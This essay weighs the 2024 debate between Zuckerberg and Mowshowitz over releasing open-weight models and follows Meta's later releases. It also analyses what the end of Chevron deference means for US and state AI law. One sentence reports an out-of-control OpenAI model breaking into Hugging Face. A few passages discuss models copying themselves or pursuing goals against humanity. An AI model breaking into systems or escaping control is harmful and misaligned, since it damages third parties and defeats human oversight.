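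The contrast is real, but he overstated it. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of badly secured cameras and routers, most of them running Linux, and attackers used them to knock websites offline. Many of the devices' owners never noticed. People can still repair or unplug such devices, but nobody can make every holder of a dangerous model delete it.

Model weights are also harder to inspect than source code. A programmer can find a faulty line in Linux and correct it. Researchers can test an open-weight model much more freely than a closed one, but they cannot find its faults by reading its billions of numbers.

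This is one reason critics object to calling Llama "open source." The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of the term, wrote in 2023 that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing for Open Source AI*. Meta restricted Llama 3.1 too, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission, and kept the training data private. Mowshowitz called Meta an open-weights company and thought it was wise to keep its other secrets.

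Zuckerberg defended the license in a second interview with Patel, in 2025. He said the complaints came mostly from "open-source purists" and that it was reasonable to expect very large companies to talk to Meta before selling its model. The requirement may be fair to those companies, but Linux has no such rule, and Zuckerberg admired Linux in large part because no one company controls it.

### Do equal tools favor the defender?

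Zuckerberg offered Meta's social networks as evidence that defenders win, because Meta's AI catches attackers who have weaker systems. Mowshowitz replied that this shows the value of having better tools than the attacker, an advantage Meta would lose by giving everyone the same ones. Zuckerberg had made a similar point in April, when he said a weaker AI would have less success against a system protected by a stronger one. In July he relied instead on defenders having more computing power. He did not explain why this would determine who wins, and Mowshowitz saw no reason to assume it would.

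The answer depends on the kind of attack. Suppose 100 companies use the same model as the attackers to look for security holes, and each has a 99 percent chance of fixing its holes in time. The chance that attackers get into at least one company is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With most computer crime, only the breached companies and their customers suffer the damage, and the other companies are safer than before. But a single successful attack with a contagious disease endangers everyone, and a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update.

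An incident in 2026 supports Zuckerberg on computer security, though it has no bearing on biological weapons. An out-of-control OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Closed models had limits on cybersecurity work, so Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model, according to 凤凰网's *扎克伯格：与中国相比，美国有个明显劣势* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. The attacking model was also closed, so keeping weights private did not prevent the attack, and it made the defense harder.

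### Is publishing a model any worse than losing it to spies?

Mowshowitz agreed that AI companies had poor security and concluded that they should improve it. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom he quoted, was glad that Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B but rejected Zuckerberg's argument about theft. Heim wrote that spies who steal a model keep it secret so that they can exploit it, while publication gives it to everyone, including groups that could not have stolen it.

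Heim also thought that weights were easier to protect than code or ideas because the files are large. At two bytes per weight, the 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, while a training method might fit in an email. If the model's owner limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy the weights over the network. Heim thought companies should make theft harder, though he did not think that protecting weights was easy.

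Mowshowitz drew a conclusion from Zuckerberg's premise that Zuckerberg did not consider. If no one can keep a model secret, then any dangerous model will end up in the wrong hands, and the only safe time to stop it is before anyone trains it.

But a country can also catch up without stealing or downloading anything. Arthur Breitman, whom Mowshowitz quoted against Zuckerberg, had no doubt that China could build a model like Llama 3.1 itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model, V3, about five months after Llama 3.1. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's closed models, which requires only the models' answers. So Zuckerberg was right that closing the weights would not keep China far behind, even if he was wrong to treat theft and publication as much the same.

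Mowshowitz worried that the release would mainly help America's rivals. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Meta's license banned military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it. Mowshowitz had predicted that Meta's conditions would not stop people, "especially those overseas including in China." Meta replied that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in AI. The report supports Mowshowitz's prediction about the license, but a chatbot based on an old, small model is weak evidence of military harm.

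### What limit did Mowshowitz want?

Zuckerberg compared a world with open models to one in which all the leading models were closed. Mowshowitz called this a false choice. He thought the dispute was about whether open models should have some upper limit on their ability at a given time, or at least follow ordinary safety rules. He had "zero problem" with the release of the 70B model and accepted the 405B too, but he could not accept a promise to keep releasing stronger models whatever they could do. He would have called the whole thing good if Zuckerberg had agreed that there should be a limit and merely set it higher.

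Mowshowitz's main objection was that a release is permanent. If a later model turned out to be dangerous, he argued, governments could control it only by monitoring computers everywhere. This is his strongest argument, and Zuckerberg did not answer it.

Mowshowitz also wrote, inaccurately, that Zuckerberg did not mention catastrophic risk "even to deny" it. Zuckerberg's unintentional harms included models that might copy themselves or pursue a goal to humanity's detriment. But his only answer was that outsiders could examine open models. He did not explain how anyone would stop the copies after finding a fault. Nor did he discuss whether competition might push people to give AI agents more and more authority, one of Mowshowitz's main fears.

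It is also unclear whether Zuckerberg promised to keep Llama open without limits. He wrote that it had to stay open "generation after generation" to become the standard, but also that Meta tested its models for risks before release. Mowshowitz conceded that the essay might be hype and that Zuckerberg might still withhold a model one day.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, recommended Zuckerberg's essay and thought it covered all the major arguments for open AI. Others were closer to Mowshowitz's position. Andrew Critch had looked forward to the release and praised it, but warned that releasing a frontier model would eventually become irresponsible. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, co-founder of Creative Commons and longtime defender of free software, argued in *The Economist* that the most capable models should not be freely available. The Carnegie Endowment,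 a think tank, brought together experts with differing views that summer and described an "emerging consensus" that openness is a matter of degree. That view fits the positions of Mowshowitz, Critch and Lessig better than it fits Zuckerberg's essay.

Some people thought experience had already shown that worries about open models were unfounded. One Twitter user asked Jeffrey Ladish whether open models had still not had any meaningful bad consequences, and another offered to bet with him on how much harm they would do. Mowshowitz thought Ladish should get favorable odds, because most releases would do little harm but a rare one might do a great deal. Mowshowitz had also predicted that nothing especially bad would follow from this release, so both sides expected a quiet two years, which makes his warning hard to test. He did not say in the post what capabilities would lead him to oppose a model's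 release.

### What did Meta do next?

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Zuckerberg told Patel that it was about as good as DeepSeek's models on text and that people would generally prefer it. People did not prefer Llama 4, and 凤凰网 attributes Meta's later change of strategy to the poor reception. Mowshowitz had "strongly" and correctly predicted that Llama would not become the industry standard Zuckerberg expected it to be.

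In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter on superintelligence (AI beyond human ability), reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025). He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." He had told Patel something similar in April 2024. Meta then kept its next models, the first in its Muse series, closed, so Mowshowitz's fear that Meta would release every model until someone stopped it did not come true. Safety may not have been the reason, since Meta also had commercial reasons to change course after Llama 4 failed.

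The short pause ended on August 10, 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a home computer with one graphics card. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported that the model is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that allows commercial use.

The same day, Meta published a much longer essay by Zuckerberg, *The Future is for Everyone*. Fortune (2026) reported that critics called it fantastical. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that wants to destroy Meta's business model, said it "unfortunately" had to agree with him that open AI protects against concentrated power.

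In the new essay Zuckerberg took up several subjects that Mowshowitz had accused him of avoiding:

- **Defenders' advantage.** He wrote that defenders would have more computing power and sometimes better models too. He also proposed giving the government early versions of new models so that it could fix weaknesses in critical systems. This comes close to accepting Mowshowitz's point that defenders need better tools.
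- **Biological weapons.** He urged humility, and proposed tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. If harmful cases appeared, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy." But Meta could apply a new strategy only to future models, because it could not recall the weights it had already released.
- **Loss of control.** He hoped that many AI agents serving different people would keep one another in check. He also acknowledged that a company that did not let its AI work on improving itself would fall behind. That is the kind of competitive pressure that worried Mowshowitz, and Zuckerberg's answer depends on most computing power staying under people's direction.

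He also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check whether each model met them. Mowshowitz had wanted some limit of this kind, though its value depends on the criteria.

In October Meta released a far larger model (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). It has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. Because it can run on two Apple desktop computers, Mowshowitz's point about permanence is stronger than it was in 2024, when running the 405B took a powerful server. Meta gave the model extra safety training and reported that it met the company's thresholds for release. It published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report later, by which time anyone could have downloaded the model. This time Meta called the model "open-weight," and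 the license limits commercial use.

### Who benefits from China's lead in open models?

By August 2026 Chinese companies led in open-weight models. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) names Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as rivals to the best American systems, though the strongest closed models are still some months ahead. Zuckerberg was right that open models would stay close to the frontier, but they have not replaced closed ones the way Linux replaced Unix.

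Zuckerberg had also argued that closing American models would make the United States more likely to fall behind. Mowshowitz had called the idea that openness would keep the country ahead "Obvious Nonsense." Although China's lead seems to support Zuckerberg, because Chinese developers filled the gap that Meta left, openness had not kept Meta itself ahead. DeepSeek's R1 was ahead of Llama in January 2025, when Meta was still giving its best models away.

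Zuckerberg was mistaken to worry, as he told Patel in 2025, that other companies might be releasing open models only to compete with Meta and might stop if Meta did. Chinese companies kept releasing them while Meta's newest models were closed.

Their success has created a problem that neither man discussed much in 2024. 凤凰网 notes that open-weight models usually cost less than the leading closed ones and that users can customize them. Zuckerberg had listed both advantages for developers, and they now give American companies a reason to choose Chinese models. But in the same interview with Patel, he worried that code written by a model with ties to another government might contain hidden weaknesses that government's spies could exploit.

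Even so, Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models because he thinks doing so would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate power. He has instead asked the government to lower barriers for American developers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). He particularly wants fewer limits on training data and distillation. Looser rules on distillation would help Meta learn from its closed competitors. If they applied to everyone, they would also make it easier for others to copy American models without access to their weights.

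## What did the end of Chevron deference mean for AI regulation?

Mowshowitz wanted a limit on which models companies could release, which someone would have to write and enforce. Congress has passed few laws about AI, so federal agencies have mostly relied on statutes older than the technology. On June 28, 2024, the Supreme Court gave them less room to do so by ending Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

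In *AI #71*, Mowshowitz called the decision right and guessed that it would change little. His guess has held up fairly well for AI, mainly because a change of president and Congress's inaction mattered more than the ruling.

### The old test and the new one

The doctrine came from a 1984 case about air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency had let states count all of a plant's polluting equipment as one "stationary source." An environmental group sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the agency. The Court told judges to ask first whether Congress had directly answered the question at issue. If it had, they applied that answer. If the law was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one they would not have chosen themselves.

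The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had sued because they objected to paying for the federal observers on their boats. Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that tells courts to decide "all relevant questions of law." He wrote that agencies "have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. Courts do." Judges must now find the best reading of a law themselves, though an agency's view can still persuade them, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is.

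Congress can still hand decisions to an agency by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate." A judge then checks that the agency stayed within the power it received and gave reasons for its decision.

Before the ruling, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, gave an example in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024). The Department of Energy could set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" and applied them to motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the word ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. Today the judge would have to decide what "small" means. But if Congress had told the department to define the term, the department would probably still win. Bullock suggested that Congress could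 likewise tell an agency to define "frontier model."

The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016, though lower courts still did. When the Court overruled Chevron, it left in force earlier decisions that relied on the doctrine. In Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, the policy writer Dean Ball therefore expected the effects to take years to appear and perhaps to be smaller than forecast.

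### How a court would have reviewed the 10^26 FLOP rule

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI. It required companies to notify the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and to report their safety tests and how they protected the weights. Llama 3.1 405B fell below the threshold. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, called a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defense. Biden used the part of the Act that lets the government gather information, as the legal site Lawfare explained.

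Suppose a company had refused to report, arguing that a commercial chatbot has nothing to do with defense production. Chevron covered agencies' readings of the law, so the dispute would have been about a Commerce Department regulation. Under Chevron, a judge who found the Defense Production Act unclear would have asked only whether the department's reading was permissible. A judge must now decide whether the best reading of the Act covers such reports.

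The government would probably have won either way. The Act lets the president demand information that is "necessary or appropriate" to administer it, which is the kind of flexible language Roberts described. Ball thought the Act plainly allowed the reporting duty. The ruling would have mattered more if the department had tried to go beyond that duty, for example by claiming it could also tell a company to change its safety practices.

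Ball worried that officials would do this informally, in emails to the companies. Officials might object to a safety practice or want a release delayed until after an election. Only the company could sue, and Ball was unsure on what grounds.

No court settled the matter. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the regulation.

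### Mowshowitz's argument

Mowshowitz thought the ruling weakened an argument often made by opponents of new AI laws, that existing law was enough, because much of that law would reach AI only if an agency stretched it. He thought the case against state regulation was weaker for the same reason. He expected that any future federal law would have to settle more questions in advance and grant power more explicitly. He also wondered whether Congress might overcompensate by giving agencies too much power, now that courts would no longer resolve doubts in their favor.

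The Center for AI Policy's *Supreme Court's Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action*, published on the day of the decision, urged Congress to create an expert AI regulator with explicit authority to adjust the rules. Mowshowitz thought it unrealistic to expect Congress to start doing its job. He was pleased with the ruling but warned people against cheering for a government that worked badly.

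A LessWrong commenter was surprised that Mowshowitz approved of the decision, which the commenter saw as the Court taking yet more power for the judiciary. The commenter doubted that Congress could always write laws that were complete, unambiguous and also good policy, and trusted the Food and Drug Administration on drug safety far more than a Texas judge whom the plaintiffs had picked by choosing where to sue. Justice Elena Kagan argued similarly in her dissent, and named the rules for developing AI among the matters in which judges would now play a "commanding role."

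Roberts answered that Congress can delegate power whenever it wants an expert to decide. That works for questions Congress foresees, but it helps much less when old laws are applied to new technology, where the gaps are accidental and Congress may take years to fill them. Ball agreed with Roberts on the law but noticed that the same Court kept avoiding clear decisions about the internet.

### Did agencies lose their flexibility?

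Deb Raji, who researches how to audit AI systems, thought the ruling gutted the government's ability to respond to AI, because that ability had depended entirely on agencies' power to write rules. The privacy group EPIC called federal AI regulation "in limbo." Bullock's analysis supported their concern. Courts had been especially deferential to agencies on fast-changing technical subjects, and agencies were applying some very old statutory language to AI, such as the 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces.

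The clearest evidence for Raji's view comes from telecommunications. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites. Another court had upheld similar rules under Chevron. This time the judges interpreted the statute themselves and decided that the commission lacked the power to impose the rules. Yet the commission had adopted, repealed and readopted the rules as presidents changed, and Roberts had criticized Chevron for allowing such reversals. In June 2025 the Supreme Court also held that trial judges need not follow the commission's reading of a law on unwanted calls and faxes.

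AI regulation is a weaker test of the ruling's effects, because agencies had written hardly any binding rules for AI. The FTC did finish a rule against fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, seven weeks after Loper Bright. Trump's repeal of the 2023 executive order removed more federal oversight of advanced AI than any court did.

Justin Slaughter, who worked on policy at the crypto investment firm Paradigm, expected agencies to bring more enforcement cases instead of writing rules. A senior official had told him that this Supreme Court found it easier to strike down regulations. In September 2024 the FTC did announce five such cases, against companies it accused of deceiving people with AI or with claims about it. But the lawyer Matt Bruenig had pointed out that agencies already worked this way under Chevron. The National Labor Relations Board had spent years on a formal rule, and a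 Texas judge then struck it down.

Slaughter doubted that the Supreme Court would accept this approach either. The one relevant ruling suggests he was wrong, though it concerned a different question, the companies' claim to a jury trial. In June 2026 the Court voted eight to one to back the Federal Communications Commission's fines on AT&T and Verizon for selling customers' location data, as Bode (2026) reported on Techdirt.

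Technology investors and founders were more optimistic. Balaji Srinivasan, an investor, wrote that "technology is about to accelerate." Austen Allred, who founded a coding school, said the ruling might be the most important event for startups in a long time. Both had the Securities and Exchange Commission's treatment of crypto companies in mind. Mowshowitz answered that the commission had clear authority over securities, including those on a blockchain. He also feared that startups, which wanted to know in advance what was legal, would get fewer written rules and more case-by-case decisions.

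Crypto companies got much of what they wanted through the 2024 election rather than the end of Chevron deference. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against the exchange Coinbase in February 2025, a month after Trump took office.

### SB 1047 and the law that followed it

Chevron deference applied to federal agencies, so ending it had almost no effect on SB 1047, the California bill Mowshowitz supported that summer. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut a model down.

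The bill covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. A state board could raise the compute threshold, but nobody could lower the $100 million floor. Mowshowitz called this the most important thing to know about the bill in *AI #77*, because only 24 percent of the people in one survey were confident that the bill would not affect older models.

The bill priced computing at market rates. At the chip rental prices and efficiency of Llama 3.1's training run, 10^26 FLOP would have cost roughly $163 million to $245 million, so the compute threshold would initially have determined which models the bill covered. Once computing became cheap enough, the cost floor would have determined coverage instead.

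In August, legislators weakened the bill. Developers now had to take "reasonable care," a standard already in common law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, as an earlier version had required. They were responsible only for harm they had caused or materially enabled. The amendments removed the perjury penalties and a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division. They also limited fines in cases without harm or an imminent risk. Anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning another company's model became responsible for the result. Mowshowitz wrote, "It's a good bill, sir," though he missed some of the old provisions.

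Opponents complained that the bill did not specify the safety tests or who would sit on the board. Eight California members of Congress signed a letter opposing it. Ball warned that "the word 'reasonable' is bigger than it looks," meaning that officials and judges could interpret it broadly. Roon, the pseudonymous OpenAI employee, thought "probably no viable regulation" would even mildly change the risk, because research would make a bill's terms outdated before it became law.

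Mowshowitz replied that "reasonable" was an ordinary legal standard and that Anthropic had already written down procedures a company could follow. He argued that no such law names its board members or fixes every test in advance, and that the same companies would have complained more loudly about one that did. These are good answers to most of the complaints. But he also accused many opponents of lying, while admitting that the amendments had resolved several valid objections. Ball's concern was fair, and dropping the specialist agency made it stronger, because judges and juries would have decided more of what was reasonable.

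Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a "false sense of security," since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. His objection was partly to the cost floor, which Mowshowitz had offered as reassurance.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also singles out large models, keeping the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. It requires much less than SB 1047, with no duty to build in a way to shut models down and no general duty of reasonable care. New York's governor signed a similar law that December.

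### Can the federal government override state AI laws?

Mowshowitz was right that states would have a stronger case for acting while federal law stood still. A proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump issued an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and cut states with "onerous" ones off from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later states were regulating AI more than before.

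The order also told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The commission had 90 days (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026) but published its proposed statement only on July 1, 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the commission conceded that the FTC Act does not expressly override state law, but argued that a developer deceives users if it secretly steers a model away from what they asked for, even to obey a state. On this argument, a state law that required such steering would conflict with the federal ban on deception and would have to give way.

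EPIC (2026) replied that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive and that the commission has no power to override state laws. The digital rights group EFF (2026) agreed that the commission lacks this power and added that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the commission a judge of which AI outputs were accurate enough.

The critics have the better legal argument. A federal agency can override state law with a valid regulation if Congress authorized it to write one, but a policy statement does not bind courts. After Loper Bright, judges would decide for themselves what counts as deception, and even under Chevron they seldom deferred to such statements. The commission's theory also concerns undisclosed steering, so a company could often comply with both state and federal law by telling its users what it had changed.

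Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute whom Mowshowitz quoted at length, forecast that a weak legal argument can still influence people who want to avoid a lawsuit. He expected agencies to rely more on soft law: guidance, workshops, recommended practices and private pressure. They would replace "shall" and "must" with "should consider" and "might want to," and courts would rarely get a chance to review the result. Mowshowitz wrote, "If you ban hard you get soft," and feared that Thierer was right.

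Thierer's forecast has come closest to what happened, although agencies had used soft law long before the ruling. EFF warned that the vagueness of the FTC's statement invited officials to pressure AI companies informally. Lawfare analyzed a more direct case from early 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, apparently relying on the Act's power to compel companies. Thierer had mainly expected regulators to push companies to do more about safety, but much of the pressure since then has been on states to require less.

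Colorado shows how hard the effect is to measure. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to consumers. But legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025 after businesses objected.

Only Congress clearly has the power to override state laws, and it has not done so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to suspend some state laws for three years. Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are among the main subjects of SB 53. In November Trahan called for a version that would let more protective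 state laws stand.

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must still survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Trahan's version would also require someone to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Under Loper Bright, judges would make that decision unless Congress expressly gave it to an agency.
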